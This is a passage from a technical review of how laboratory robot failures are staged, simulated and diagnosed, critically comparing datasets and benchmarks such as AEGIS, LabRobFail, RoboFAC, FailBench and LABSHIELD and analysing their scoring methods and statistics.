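Staged faults cannot show how often faults normally occur, because the researchers decide how many to stage. They also choose the mix of faults, which affects the overall detection rate. In the recorded pipetting tests, *AEGIS* flagged five out of six failures to dispense but only one out of six air bubbles. At those rates, *AEGIS* would catch about 30% of pipetting faults in a laboratory where four-fifths were bubbles and the rest were failures to dispense. With the proportions reversed, it would catch about 70%. A laboratory that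 had counted its own faults could weight the staged results to match its own mix, and the resulting detection rate would be more useful than the published average.

Detection also depends on the size of the fault. *AEGIS* reports that its program flagged all three cases in which three-quarters of the liquid was deliberately left in the tip, two of three when half remained, and one of three when a quarter remained. Staging only large faults will make a detector look better than it is.

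The tests above also underrepresent normal operation. They contain about as many faults as normal cases, or more, so they do not show how many alarms would be false in daily use. *AEGIS* is a partial exception, because each live run contained several normal wells for every planted fault.

Unforeseen faults are harder to test for, because anyone who stages a fault has already thought of it. For example, in one series of 51 trials in PREVENT, the model that names hazards made five errors, most of them when an obstruction and a spill appeared in the same picture. The model had been trained on each of these but never on the two together. Researchers can make such tests harder by having an outsider choose the faults, as RABIT's developers did, or by leaving one type of fault out of the training data and testing the system on it.

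Some faults are difficult to produce on demand. *AEGIS* tested air bubbles only in recordings, because visible ones could not be produced reliably during a live run, and even some of the recorded bubbles may have been too small for the camera. None of these studies staged a slow fault, such as a pump that wears out over several weeks. *AEGIS* might be especially prone to miss one, because it treats the first six wells of each run as normal. If the pipette were already delivering too little in all six, *AEGIS* would treat that smaller volume as normal.

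The most dangerous faults are missing from these experiments because they would be unsafe to stage. Veeramani and colleagues used ethanol, acetone and isopropanol, which are flammable but not very toxic. Wu and colleagues had an operator clean up a simulated chemical spill with the remote-controlled arm, and *Chemist Eye* used actors and fires marked on a map. To study a runaway reaction or a toxic leak, researchers have to rely on harmless substitutes, recordings and simulation.

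## Failures generated in simulation

A simulated acid spill harms nobody, and the program can refill the flask and repeat the pour a thousand times. It can also record the exact cause and time of each fault, because it introduced the fault. Researchers use simulated faults mainly to train vision-language models to detect and explain failures, since working laboratories have recorded too few failures for that. The main uncertainty is whether simulated faults resemble those in real laboratories.

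### Household robots came first

The basic method is to alter a successful run so that it fails. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, applied it to 79 simulated tasks, such as putting a cube in a drawer. Their simulator stores each task as keyframes, the few poses that the arm must pass through. Their program, FailGen, altered these keyframes in seven ways. The gripper might fail to close or let go too early; the arm might go to the wrong place, turn by the wrong amount or not turn at all; or the robot might do steps out of order or pick up the wrong object. FailGen tried every kind of fault at every keyframe and used the simulator's success check to find which ones could make the task fail.

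This produced 49,000 pairs of images and questions, which the researchers used to train a vision-language model, also called AHA. On 130 questions from a different simulator, the model always judged correctly whether a step had succeeded. On recordings of a real robot arm, it was right 64% of the time. Training in simulation may not explain the drop. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had seen only five examples, also fell from 97% to 57% on the same tests, so the real recordings were probably harder. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their model's explanations stay close to the faults in its training data.

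In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) used video instead of still images and collected 8,960 simulated failures and 480 real ones. Their model, trained only on simulated runs, identifies the failed step and suggests a correction, such as a direction in which to move the gripper. It scored 82 to 85 out of 100 on four groups of simulated tasks, but 69 on real video. GPT-4o scored 42 to 62 on the simulated tasks and 66 on the real video, so the trained model's lead shrank from at least 21 points to 3. GPT-4o did not score lower on the real video, which suggests that much of what the trained model had learned was specific to the simulator.

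Ye and colleagues also had the model supervise a real arm that moved cubes. With the model's corrections, the arm succeeded within five attempts 61% of the time, compared with 48% when it retried without them. The published rates suggest 20 trials of each of four tasks, few enough that the difference could be due to chance.

To keep the labels accurate, they discarded simulated runs in which the arm hit something unexpectedly or disturbed other objects. This makes each failure easy to classify, but real failures are often messier. For example, a gripper that misses a vial may well knock over the one beside it.

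Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, criticized earlier work for relying on simulation and took about two-fifths of their 36,000 examples from recordings of real robots. Nearly all of those recordings showed successes, so the researchers created failures by keeping the images and changing the instruction. For example, a recording of a robot putting a spoon into a pot becomes a failure if the instruction was to put it beside the pot. In other examples, they replaced the final image with the first, so that the robot seemed to have done nothing. None of these constructed failures shows an object slipping or breaking.

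They also checked whether their simulated faults occurred in realistic proportions. They ran an existing robot program on 92 simulated tasks, labeled three of its failures on each, and found a similar mix of faults. Taking three failures per task gives an easy task as much weight as one the robot nearly always fails, so the match is only approximate, but most such datasets offer less evidence.

The resulting model correctly judged 86% of the robot's steps in the real recordings on which AHA had done poorly, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Both scored 77% on recordings the researchers made with their own robot arm. RoboFAC's model scored only 54% on those, barely better than guessing, perhaps partly because it had been trained on video and this test used images from before and after each step.

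### What laboratory simulators leave out

None of this work involved laboratory equipment. *LabVLA* notes that the usual robot datasets rarely include pipettes, centrifuges or transparent liquids. Two simulators from 2025 supply some of what is missing.

*LabUtopia* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates chemistry laboratories in which robot arms pour, stir and heat. Objects have realistic weight and friction, and liquids flow. To model reactions, the simulator stores the color, molar mass and acidity of 200 common substances. A language model makes an educated guess at what a given mixture would produce, without calculating the reaction, and the simulator changes the liquid's appearance to match.

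LabUtopia counts a pour as successful if the arm tilts the flask far enough above the target, returns it upright and holds it steady. The criteria do not include how much liquid arrived, so a robot that delivered 5 milliliters instead of 10 could pass.

*AutoBio* (Lan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates biology equipment in more mechanical detail, including the threads on screw caps and the clicks of a stepped knob. It models liquids more simply, with a flat surface that swings like a pendulum as the container moves. This is quick to compute but leaves out waves and pouring, so a tube that tips over can't spill. *DexBioLab* (2026), another biology simulator, adds flames, vapor and bubbles that change the camera images during a task.

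LabUtopia and AutoBio both train robots on successful demonstrations. Scripts with access to every object's position generate them, 150 per task in LabUtopia's experiments and 100 in AutoBio's. The demonstrations show the gripper centered on a flask many times but never two centimeters to one side, so a policy trained on them has no example of how to recover from there. They also contain no failures that a model could learn to explain.

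The trained policies often fail. On a seven-step task of cleaning a beaker, the better of LabUtopia's two policies completed the first step 99.3% of the time and the last step 1.6% of the time. But Li and colleagues score each run only as a success or a failure, and Lan and colleagues do the same for eight of the nine tasks they tested. They describe some common problems, such as an arm that hovered over a heater's button until time ran out. To use these runs as training data, someone would still have to label what went wrong in each and when.

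### One pour, spoiled in three ways

In *LabRobFail*, Wang and colleagues built a failure generator on top of LabUtopia's physics engine. It starts from a task that works, written as a list of keyframes:

τ = {(*T*₁, *g*₁, *o*₁), (*T*₂, *g*₂, *o*₂), …, (*T*ₙ, *g*ₙ, *o*ₙ)}.

Here *T* is the gripper's target pose, made up of a position *p* and an orientation *R*, *g* is the gripper's state (open or closed), and *o* is the object involved. A pour from a flask into a beaker might have five keyframes. This example and its numbers are invented, but the formulas come from Wang and colleagues.

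| Keyframe | Target pose | Gripper | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Around the flask | Closed | Flask |
| 2 | Above the beaker, upright | Closed | Beaker |
| 3 | Above the beaker, tilted | Closed | Beaker |
| 4 | Above the beaker, upright | Closed | Beaker |
| 5 | At the flask's original place | Open | Flask |

The generator can first disturb the arm's movements. It adds a random shift ε to a position and a random turn ω to an orientation:

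*p*′ = *p* + ε  and  *R*′ = *R* · Exp(ω).

Both come from normal distributions centered on zero. Exp converts the three numbers in ω into a rotation by an angle equal to the length of ω, so a length of 0.17 radians turns the gripper by about 10 degrees. At keyframe 3, that could leave the flask tilted too little to pour out all the liquid.

Larger shifts make the liquid more likely to miss the beaker. Suppose the beaker's mouth is 7 centimeters wide and the liquid falls in the center without a shift. If the shift has a standard deviation of σ centimeters in each horizontal direction, the chance of missing the beaker is exp(−3.5²/2σ²). This is 0.2% when σ is 1, 22% when σ is 2 and 51% when σ is 3.

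The generator also corrupts gripper commands with a set probability. If keyframe 1 loses its command to close, the arm moves to the beaker without the flask and performs the pouring motion.

Other faults leave the arm's instructions alone and change the physics. The generator multiplies a property ψ, such as friction, mass or viscosity, by a random factor:

ψ′ = ψ(1 + δ),

where δ is equally likely to take any value between −α and α. Suppose that the full flask weighs 300 grams, two fingers each press on it with a force of 4 newtons, and the coefficient of friction is normally 0.5. The flask slips if friction falls below about 0.37. With α = 0.4, friction varies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the flask slips in about 17% of runs. With α = 0.2, friction never falls below 0.4 and the flask never slips. Raising the viscosity causes a quieter failure, because a thicker liquid pours more slowly and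 some of it may remain when the arm turns the flask upright.

Finally, the generator can change the logic of the task. A reordering π runs the keyframes in a new sequence, *T*π(1), *T*π(2) and so on. If keyframe 1 comes after keyframe 4, the arm makes the pouring motion with an empty gripper and then picks up the flask. Wang and colleagues also use this notation for skipped steps, although strictly speaking a reordering cannot leave anything out. A substitution *M*(*o*) replaces one object with another, so the arm might pour correctly but from the neighboring flask.

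The complete procedure alters the movements, then the logic, and runs the result under the altered physics:

τ′ = Φ_sem(Φ_ctrl(τ)), run with the properties Φ_phy(Ψ).

Φ stands for each set of changes and Ψ for the full list of physical properties. Settings chosen in advance determine which keyframes can change and by how much. In this formulation, one run can contain several faults. A flask might be both off-center and slippery, and a label naming only one cause would then be incomplete.

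### Eleven types of fault

Wang and colleagues used the generator to make more than 20,000 trajectories covering over 70 tasks. The tasks range from single actions of up to 10 frames to procedures of more than 50 frames. The dataset pairs failures with successes under the same conditions, so that the fault is the main difference between them. Without such pairs, a model might learn to associate failure with a certain bench or flask.

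OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the labels by turning the simulator's record of each run into questions and answers for a six-part test. A rule-based filter removed answers that had the wrong format, gave an impossible frame number or contradicted the record. People then inspected a random sample of the remaining answers and had any bad ones regenerated. An error that passes the filter therefore stays in the data unless it is in the sample, and Wang and colleagues do not say how many errors the inspectors found.

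The dataset has five categories of failure, divided into 11 types:

| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misplaced object, misplaced operation, misaligned grasp | The gripper closes beside the glassware |
| Grasping | Gripper control failure, slipping object | A beaker falls on the way to its target |
| Motion | Wrong pose, incomplete movement | The arm stops just before a button |
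| Logic | Reversed steps, omitted step | The arm stirs without a stirring rod |
| Safety | Protocol violation, improper handling | The arm does not return a flask to its place |

Some of these distinctions would be hard to make from a recording. In the examples of reversed steps and of an omitted step, the arm makes a stirring motion without first picking up the glass rod. A viewer could tell the two apart only by waiting to see whether the arm picked up the rod later.

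The perception category has a similar problem. None of the generator's three kinds of change affects what a camera sees, so it presumably produces a "perception failure" by shifting a target, much as it produces a movement failure. The label describes what the designers meant the fault to represent. In a real laboratory, a gripper might close beside a vial because of a dirty camera, a loose joint or a misplaced rack, and each needs a different repair.

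RoboFAC already tested whether models could find the failed step and suggest a corrective movement, although the comparison table in *LabRobFail* marks it as lacking both abilities. LabRobFail differs in its level of detail, since it requires the exact frame and has a severity scale.

### Mild accidents at chosen frequencies

One of the best reasons to use simulation is that it can stage dangerous accidents safely, but LabRobFail makes little visible use of this. Wang and colleagues describe the safety category as covering hazardous mixtures and risks of catastrophic damage or injury. Their two worked examples are much milder failures, which could ruin an experiment but don't resemble a fire or a toxic release. In one, the arm pours from a flask and doesn't put it back in its original place. In the other, a stirring rod meets the beaker at the wrong angle and doesn't go in, so the liquid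 isn't stirred.

The answer options for severity are similarly limited. Any spill counts as "risk level", so a model could score perfectly on this scale without distinguishing spilled water from spilled acid. "Fatal level" means damaged equipment, and the definitions do not mention injury, fire or toxic gas.

Simulating more realistic accidents would require better modeling of chemistry as well as more faults. The generator can already substitute the wrong reagent, which is how a hazardous mixture would begin. But LabUtopia gets reaction outcomes from a language model instead of calculating heat and pressure, so it would not reliably predict how quickly a reaction runs away.

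All 11 types are also failures of a robot arm or of its plan. Working laboratories have mostly reported other kinds of fault. Emerald Cloud Lab had air bubbles in its pumps, Óptima's camera lost the droplet when a light moved, and air leaked through the film on Argonne's plates. A camera pointed at a robot arm would have shown nothing unusual in these cases. The Argonne robot that carried off an entire plate is a closer match. LabRobFail's data are therefore most relevant to laboratories where arms handle loose glassware, and much less relevant to platforms built from pumps and tubing.

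The designers choose how often each fault occurs, just as researchers do when they stage faults on real equipment. In the pouring example, changing σ from 1 to 3 centimeters raised the share of missed beakers from 0.2% to 51% without any change to the robot. Wang and colleagues also deliberately included extra multi-step tasks. These choices make sense for training, since a realistic dataset might contain only one failure in 100 runs.

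A comparison like the one in *Guardian* could show whether the proportions are realistic, but it would require counts of each type of failure in real laboratories, and hardly any such counts exist. Without them, a designer who leaves a common fault out of a simulation has no way to notice.

### Do the data help other models?

LabRobFail's data improved a model from another group, which suggests that they contain something useful. When Wang and colleagues trained AHA on the data before its usual training, its accuracy rose from 59.87% to 63.96%. When they also used other large datasets, adding LabRobFail's data raised accuracy from 68.85% to 72.74%. The gain was about four percentage points both times, so the other datasets do not seem to have made the laboratory data redundant.

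Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to types of failure missing from the other data, such as those involving liquids. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Duan and colleagues had already found that AHA improved with more simulated household failures. A fairer comparison would add the same number of household failures instead of laboratory ones. If accuracy still rose by four points, the benefit would come from the quantity of data rather than the laboratory content.

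The result also does not show that the data prepare a model for a real laboratory. Wang and colleagues trained their model entirely on synthetic data and acknowledge that real laboratories will look different from the simulated ones. RoboFAC's smaller lead on real video shows how much this difference can matter. Transparent liquids are a particular concern, since *AEGIS* missed nearly all of its planted faults with water even on a real robot. A simulator that makes water too visible would make such faults seem easier to detect than they are.

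Even within the simulation, the main test may be easier than it looks. Wang and colleagues split the data at random, with 80% for training and 10% for testing. If they did not keep each matched pair together, about four out of five test runs had a nearly identical run in the training data.

### Unfamiliar faults on a real robot

A list of 11 failure types also does not show how a model would handle a type that is not on it. *RoboVAD* (Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu, 2026) tested this with recordings of a real robot. People steered an inexpensive arm through 1,078 attempts at five tabletop tasks: moving one cube, moving several, stacking them, pouring rice and putting rings on a peg. In 616 attempts nothing went wrong. The other 462 contained failed grasps, collisions, dropped objects, bad placements or objects that stayed in the gripper when they should have been released. Some of these failures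 were operators' mistakes and others were deliberate.

The recordings continue after the first mistake for as long as the robot can still make progress. As a result, they contain 1,570 separate faults, an average of more than three for each attempt that had any. LabRobFail's test cannot represent such a sequence because the expected answer is the single frame at which the failure occurs.

Labels for real recordings are also less certain. Two of the researchers independently labeled 50 attempts and agreed completely on which ones contained a fault. They agreed less on which frames were faulty (0.79) and on the type of fault (0.71), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Labels for simulated faults avoid this disagreement only because the simulator's designers decide the type before the fault happens.

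Dura and colleagues trained detectors on the cube tasks but withheld collisions, bad placements and all rice and ring recordings from training. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen faulty frame as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50%. They designed two of the detectors themselves, and both analyze movement between frames. They trained one on normal attempts and examples of known faults, and the other on normal attempts alone.

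| Test | Trained with known faults | Trained on normal attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, familiar faults | 94.6% | 73.6% |
| Familiar tasks, new faults | 69.0% | 79.6% |
| New tasks, familiar faults | 72.0% | 65.6% |
| New tasks, new faults | 66.7% | 67.4% |

The detector trained with known faults was much better at finding faults of the same types, but it lost most of that advantage when either the task or the type of fault changed. The new faults do not seem to have been inherently harder to detect, because the detector trained only on normal attempts found them more easily than the familiar ones. None of the nine detectors in the study reached 70% when both the task and the faults were new.

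Only 60 of the 367 attempts used to train the detector contained faults. Training on thousands of simulated failures might have helped it generalize better, although nobody has tested that here. The tasks also differ greatly from laboratory work, and the closest one to pouring a reagent is pouring rice.

Still, the results are a reason not to rely only on training with named faults, however many a simulator can produce. A detector trained on normal runs, like the one in *AEGIS*, can respond to a fault outside the list, but it can't identify the fault and may raise too many false alarms to be useful by itself.

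## Testing whether models can diagnose a failed experiment

When a detector raises an alarm, the technician still needs to know what went wrong, when it began, how serious it is and what to do about it. LabRobFail tests whether vision-language models can provide this information. Wang and colleagues ask a model six questions about each simulated recording and score each answer separately.

### Six questions about an oven door

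In one recording, a robot arm fails to close the door of a drying oven. Wang and colleagues publish the expected answers on severity and correction for it. The other answers below are invented to complete the example. They assume that the gripper reaches the door at frame 4 and closes beside the handle instead of around it.

| Question | Form of the answer | Answer for the oven door |
|---|---|---|
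| Which actions make up the task? | A list in order, chosen from grasp, place, open, close, pour, shake, insert and stir | Grasp, close |
| Did anything go wrong? | Yes or no | Yes |
| At which frame? | A frame number | 4 |
| How severe is the failure? | One of four levels | "Dangerous Level" |
| What type of failure is it? | One of five categories | Perception failure |
| How should the robot correct it? | A written instruction | Grip the handle, then move the arm forward |

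The model receives a single image of 1,536 by 768 pixels rather than a video. The image contains a grid of still frames from several cameras, taken at moments when the action changes and each numbered in the top left corner. It therefore shows the end of the attempt as well as the beginning.

Each question has several wordings, and GPT-5.4 picked one at random for each recording. Some wordings of the second question need opposite answers. For the oven door, the correct answer is yes if a model is asked whether there was an error, but no if it is asked whether the robot completed the operation. A model can therefore fail by misreading either the question or the pictures.

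### Familiar and unfamiliar scenes

Wang and colleagues trained a specialized model on these questions and answers, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They retrained the entire image-processing part, because the images such models usually learn from contain little transparent glassware. They adapted the language part only through a small set of added parameters, to preserve its general reasoning. When they left the image part unchanged, accuracy on the frame question fell by 17 points. Removing the printed frame numbers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

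They compared the result with seven general models on familiar scenes and with three of those models on new scenes. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Question | Best general model, familiar scenes | Specialized, familiar scenes | Specialized, new backgrounds | Specialized, new objects | Specialized, both new | Best general model, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 47.45 | 94.45 | 93.42 | 91.53 | 89.09 | 56.09 |
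| Detection | 59.50 | 90.83 | 85.56 | 79.15 | 71.02 | 62.83 |
| Frame | 15.88 | 77.21 | 74.39 | 60.22 | 41.41 | 14.21 |
| Severity | 48.84 | 83.18 | 63.51 | 53.05 | 46.02 | 43.28 |
| Type | 42.06 | 73.21 | 72.63 | 59.86 | 48.72 | 36.54 |

On familiar scenes, the general models scored 47% to 60% on detection, where guessing would score about 50%. On the frame question they scored 6% to 16%. A random guess among ten frames would be right 10% of the time, so these scores are close to chance for the shorter recordings. GPT-5.4 scored only 52% on detection, although it had written the expected answers. It had the simulator's record of each run when it wrote them, but only the pictures when it was tested.

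The specialized model does much better than the general models on familiar scenes, but its lead shrinks when the scene changes. New glassware lowers its scores more than a new background does. When both are new, it leads the best general model by 8 points on detection, 12 on type and less than 3 on severity. Its largest remaining leads are 33 points on listing the actions and 27 on the frame question, which it still gets wrong more often than right.

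When the background is new but the objects are familiar, accuracy on failure type hardly changes, but accuracy on severity falls by 20 points. A broken beaker is equally serious against any background, so the model may partly have learned which severity level usually goes with which familiar scene.

A technician also needs several of these answers to be right at once. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the model got detection, frame, severity and type all right. If its errors on the four were independent, it would do so about 43% of the time on familiar scenes and 7% of the time when both objects and background are new. Errors probably cluster on the hardest recordings, which would raise both figures, but neither can exceed the lowest single score, which is 73% for familiar scenes and 41% for new ones.

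Even the new scenes come from the same simulator and contain the same types of fault. Evidence from other robots suggests that a real laboratory could be harder. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, mostly of robot arms doing tabletop, household and assembly tasks. The models had to say whether each attempt had succeeded. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a model catches and the share of successes it recognizes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

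The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. Five of the 13 models had special training in judging robot failures, and all five did worse than the general models they were based on. The Guardian model had the highest score of any model, 85%, on altered recordings like those its developers had created, but it scored only 51% on ordinary attempts in which people steered the arm. The RoboFAC model labelled almost every recording a failure, so it scored 100% on the one source that contained only failures and averaged 51% on the others.

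Success was easiest to judge when it depended on which object had moved. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where the outcome can depend on whether a part is fully seated. Many laboratory tasks are similar, such as pushing a vial into its holder or pressing a tip onto a pipette. Navasardyan and colleagues also read one strong model's reasoning and found that it tended to call unclear attempts successes, an error that would let visible failures go undetected in a laboratory.

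Cropping each recording to the region that decided the outcome was enough to improve Gemini 3 Flash by about two points, which suggests that LabRobFail's format may hold back the general models. A grid of ten moments from three cameras would leave each picture about 150 by 250 pixels, too few to clearly show a small gap between a gripper and a handle. The specialized model could learn to read such grids from thousands of examples, which the general models did not have.

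### Corrections that match the words

The first five questions each have a single right answer, but the correction is a sentence, so Wang and colleagues grade it by how closely its wording matches the expected answer. They use two standard measures, BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE-L from text summarization. BLEU-1 is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the expected answer, and BLEU-4 combines the matches for runs of one to four words. Both reduce the score of an answer that is too short. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both answers in the same order. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

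The expected correction for the oven door has 16 words and includes the instruction to "move the robotic arm forward". Suppose that a model writes the same sentence with "backward" in place of "forward". Fifteen of its 16 words still match, so BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L are both 15/16, or 0.94. The changed word also spoils two of the 15 two-word runs, three of the 14 three-word runs and four of the 13 four-word runs, so

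BLEU-4 = (15/16 × 13/15 × 11/14 × 9/13)^(1/4) ≈ 0.82.

On familiar scenes, the specialized model averages 0.76 for BLEU-1, 0.74 for BLEU-4 and 0.75 for ROUGE-L. The reversed instruction scores higher on all three, although it would move the arm away from the oven. The software that turns corrections into robot commands treats "forward" and "backward" as positive and negative steps along the same axis.

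An equally serious problem is that a sound correction can score poorly. "Take hold of the handle and push the door shut" scores only 0.22 on BLEU-1, 0.31 on ROUGE-L and zero on BLEU-4. The general models average 0.12 to 0.26 on BLEU-1 and 0.12 to 0.30 on ROUGE-L. Their advice may well have been bad, but these scores cannot show it. The specialized model learned the expected phrasing during training, and Wang and colleagues list just 16 sentence templates for corrections. Much of its lead on this question could therefore come from knowing the templates.

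A fairer scoring method would translate both sentences into robot commands and compare the commands. The reversed instruction would then fail, and any wording that led to the right movement would pass. Better still, the simulator could carry out the correction and check whether the door closed.

### Nearly right frames

The frame question gives no credit for near misses. If the gripper misses the handle at frame 4, answers of 3 and 40 both score zero, although the first would take a technician straight to the problem and the second would waste time. The score also doesn't reflect whether a wrong answer is too early or too late, even though only an early warning can save a sample.

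*ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) measures the error in seconds instead. It reports the average error and the share of answers within half a second and within one second of the true start. Its recordings show robot arms doing tasks outside the laboratory. When several people labeled the same failures, 99.6% of their disagreements were smaller than half a second, so the half-second tolerance covers nearly all differences between labelers.

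With this scoring, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, was better at judging whether an attempt had failed than at locating when the failure began. On recordings that averaged 12 seconds, it judged correctly whether the attempt had failed 96% of the time. It placed the start within half a second in 28% of failures and within one second in 55%. It received only one frame per second, which makes the half-second target hard to hit. On a second set of recordings, which averaged 54 seconds, it judged correctly whether the attempt had failed 67% of the time and placed the start within half a second in 9% of failures.

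ProTracer improves the timing with data that most robots already record. It uses changes in the gripper's opening and the arm's movement to choose which frames to show the model, and it also describes those movements in words. This raised the share of timings within half a second from 28% to 71% on the short recordings and from 9% to 40% on the long ones, without extra training. Some laboratories, such as the Hein Lab, already log such signals and could try the same approach.

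The correct frame is also in some doubt. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the gripper opens too early, at 13.7 seconds, but the spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds. They count the earlier moment because the robot never gets back on course after it. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), another test of robot failures, asks for the earliest observable moment, which could be the later one. LabRobFail mixes the two ideas. One wording of its question asks for the onset of the failure and another asks when the anomaly appears, so a model that answers one correctly could be wrong on the other.

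Finding when a failure began is also much easier afterwards than raising an alarm as it happens. Dong and colleagues tested four detectors that saw only what had happened so far. Three were trained only on successful attempts, and their first alarm came within half a second of the true start in less than 2% of failures. The fourth, trained on labeled starting times, did so in 19%. LabRobFail's frame score comes from complete recordings, so it is evidence of how well models can investigate a failure, not how well they can stop one. ProTracer takes 40 to 60 seconds per recording, and a robot could finish pouring in that time.

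### Two severity scales

Wang and colleagues describe severity in two incompatible ways. The main text of their paper gives four levels, namely minor, recoverable, critical and catastrophic. The appendix gives the options that models actually choose from:

| Option | Definition |
|---|---|
| Risk Level | A collision, a spill or an object that might fall |
| Dangerous Level | A person must step in before work can continue |
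| Fatal Level | Damaged equipment, and a person must step in |
| Management Incident | A breach of the rules, such as a cabinet left open |

The first three options could be read as a rough scale of harm, but the fourth does not fit on it, because an open cabinet may be trivial or dangerous depending on what is inside.

The options also overlap. The expected answer for the oven door is "Dangerous Level", but an oven left open closely resembles the example given for "Management Incident". "Dangerous Level" means that a person must step in, yet the expected correction for the same recording is for the robot to close the door itself. If the labels are inconsistent, some of the models' errors may be reasonable answers. The benchmark has no human score to show how often a careful person agrees with the labels.

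Another problem with plain accuracy is that it treats all wrong answers alike. A model that labels a spill "Fatal Level" brings someone to the laboratory unnecessarily, but one that labels a wrecked instrument "Risk Level" might leave it running all night.

### Does the diagnosis help a robot?

The most direct test of a diagnosis is whether it helps a robot finish the job. Wang and colleagues had their specialized model supervise two learned policies, OpenVLA and ACT. When the model detected a failure, it wrote a correction, and a fixed dictionary translated the wording into movements of the arm and gripper. For a fallen object, the prescribed correction is to call a person. The table gives the number of successes in 25 attempts.

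| Policy | Task | Alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Pick | 19 | 21 |
| OpenVLA | Place | 12 | 13 |
| OpenVLA | Pour | 4 | 7 |
| OpenVLA | Open drying oven | 7 | 10 |
| OpenVLA | Close drying oven | 3 | 5 |
| ACT | Pick | 16 | 17 |
| ACT | Place | 13 | 15 |
| ACT | Pour | 8 | 12 |

The gains of 4 to 16 percentage points each represent only one to four extra successes, too few to be convincing alone. In total, successes rise from 82 to 100 out of 200, a gain of 9 points. If all the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is about −1 to +19 points. Allowing for differences in task difficulty narrows it slightly, to between 0 and 18 points.

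The consistency of the results is better evidence. If the supervisor had no effect, the chance that all eight pairs would improve is less than 1 in 250. The gains also vary less than they normally would if the attempts were independent. Each supervised attempt may have started from the same position as an unsupervised one, in which case these intervals overstate the uncertainty. The supervisor probably helped, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

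It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the diagnosis. A supervised robot gets to try again after a failure, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a robot that retries without advice. Ye and colleagues made that comparison when they tested RoboFAC, and retries without advice accounted for much of their robot's success. Wang and colleagues also do not report how often the supervisor interrupted an attempt that was going well or made a failure worse.

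Even with supervision, OpenVLA failed to pour in 18 of 25 attempts and ACT in 13. In a real laboratory, many of those failures would have used up the sample.

### Understanding a real laboratory

LabRobFail's pictures are all simulated, but two other benchmarks use photographs or videos of real laboratories. Both test abilities needed to diagnose a failed run, such as recognizing equipment, following a procedure and noticing a hazard, though neither asks a model for a diagnosis.

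Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Lin and colleagues who photographed the silicone process, tested 28 models on 1,000 questions in *BEAKER*. Chemists and robotics specialists wrote all the questions and answers without AI. Most of the questions come from pictures and videos of people working in chemistry laboratories. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) used a mobile robot's cameras to photograph 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. They wrote 1,439 questions with the help of AI models, had experts check them, and tested 33 models.

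| Test | Best model | Best score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAKER, overall | Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 93.3 |
| LABSHIELD, multiple choice | OpenAI's o3 | 78.5 | 92.0 |
| LABSHIELD, open answers on safety | GPT-5.2 | 53.7 | 87.3 |
| LABSHIELD, rating high-risk scenes | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 94.5 |

BEAKER's overall score is a weighted average of very different tasks, so the individual task scores are more informative. The models did best at recognizing the operation in a four-second video, averaging 66%. They did worst at marking the exact spot to act on, such as a valve handle, averaging 9.7 out of 100, compared with 88 for chemists.

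The strict scoring of that task is justified, because a gripper sent to a point even half a valve's width off would probably fumble the valve or miss it. The benchmark draws a box around the model's chosen point, the same size as the correct box, and scores the overlap as a percentage of the two boxes' combined area. A point half a valve's width to one side scores 33, and a point a full width away scores zero.

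GPT-5.5 also did poorly on questions about safety rules and correct practice, answering 28% correctly. Guessing would score about 30% across BEAKER's multiple-choice questions about images. With only 60 questions on the topic, this small difference doesn't show that GPT-5.5 did worse than guessing, but it clearly did far worse than the chemists, who scored 95%.

Lin and colleagues asked models to put the steps of a procedure in order, using videos about 50 seconds long. Three of the stronger models were right in 44% to 48% of cases. When the researchers added a chemist's written description of the video, the same models were right in 92% to 96%. Apparently, the models could order the steps when given a description but could not reliably identify them from the frames. Better vision might therefore help a diagnosis more than better knowledge of chemistry. This fits another of BEAKER's results,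 that models specialized in chemistry scored lower overall than most general ones.

The scores may understate what the models can do, because Lin and colleagues instructed them in every prompt to answer without reasoning. They also gave each model a single turn and did not test recovery from errors. A supervisor in a laboratory could take more time, zoom in or ask for another camera angle.

### Underestimating danger

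LABSHIELD has a better severity scale than LabRobFail because each of its four levels requires a different response, which gives an error a clear practical meaning. A robot may do harmless work by itself. At low risk, it should check its work as it goes. At moderate risk, for example from broken glass or an open bottle of reagent, it should stop and alert someone. At high risk, it should refuse the task.

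Sun and colleagues also report how often a model rates a moderate- or high-risk scene as safer than it is. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 23% of these scenes, compared with 5.5% for trained people. OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score but underestimated the danger in 46% of the risky scenes, so choosing a supervisor by its multiple-choice score would have been a mistake. The published percentages imply only about 70 risky scenes, so Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 77% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 86%, and its lead over several other models could be due to chance.

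Much of the danger came from things the models missed. Models that identified more of the unsafe objects in a scene also rated its risk more accurately. Sun and colleagues examined which parts of the pictures influenced the answers and found that the models tended to overlook transparent glassware in favor of solid, high-contrast objects. Sharper pictures and views from the robot's wrist camera both helped. AEGIS had the same difficulty with clear liquid in a pipette tip, so the problem extends beyond one model or camera.

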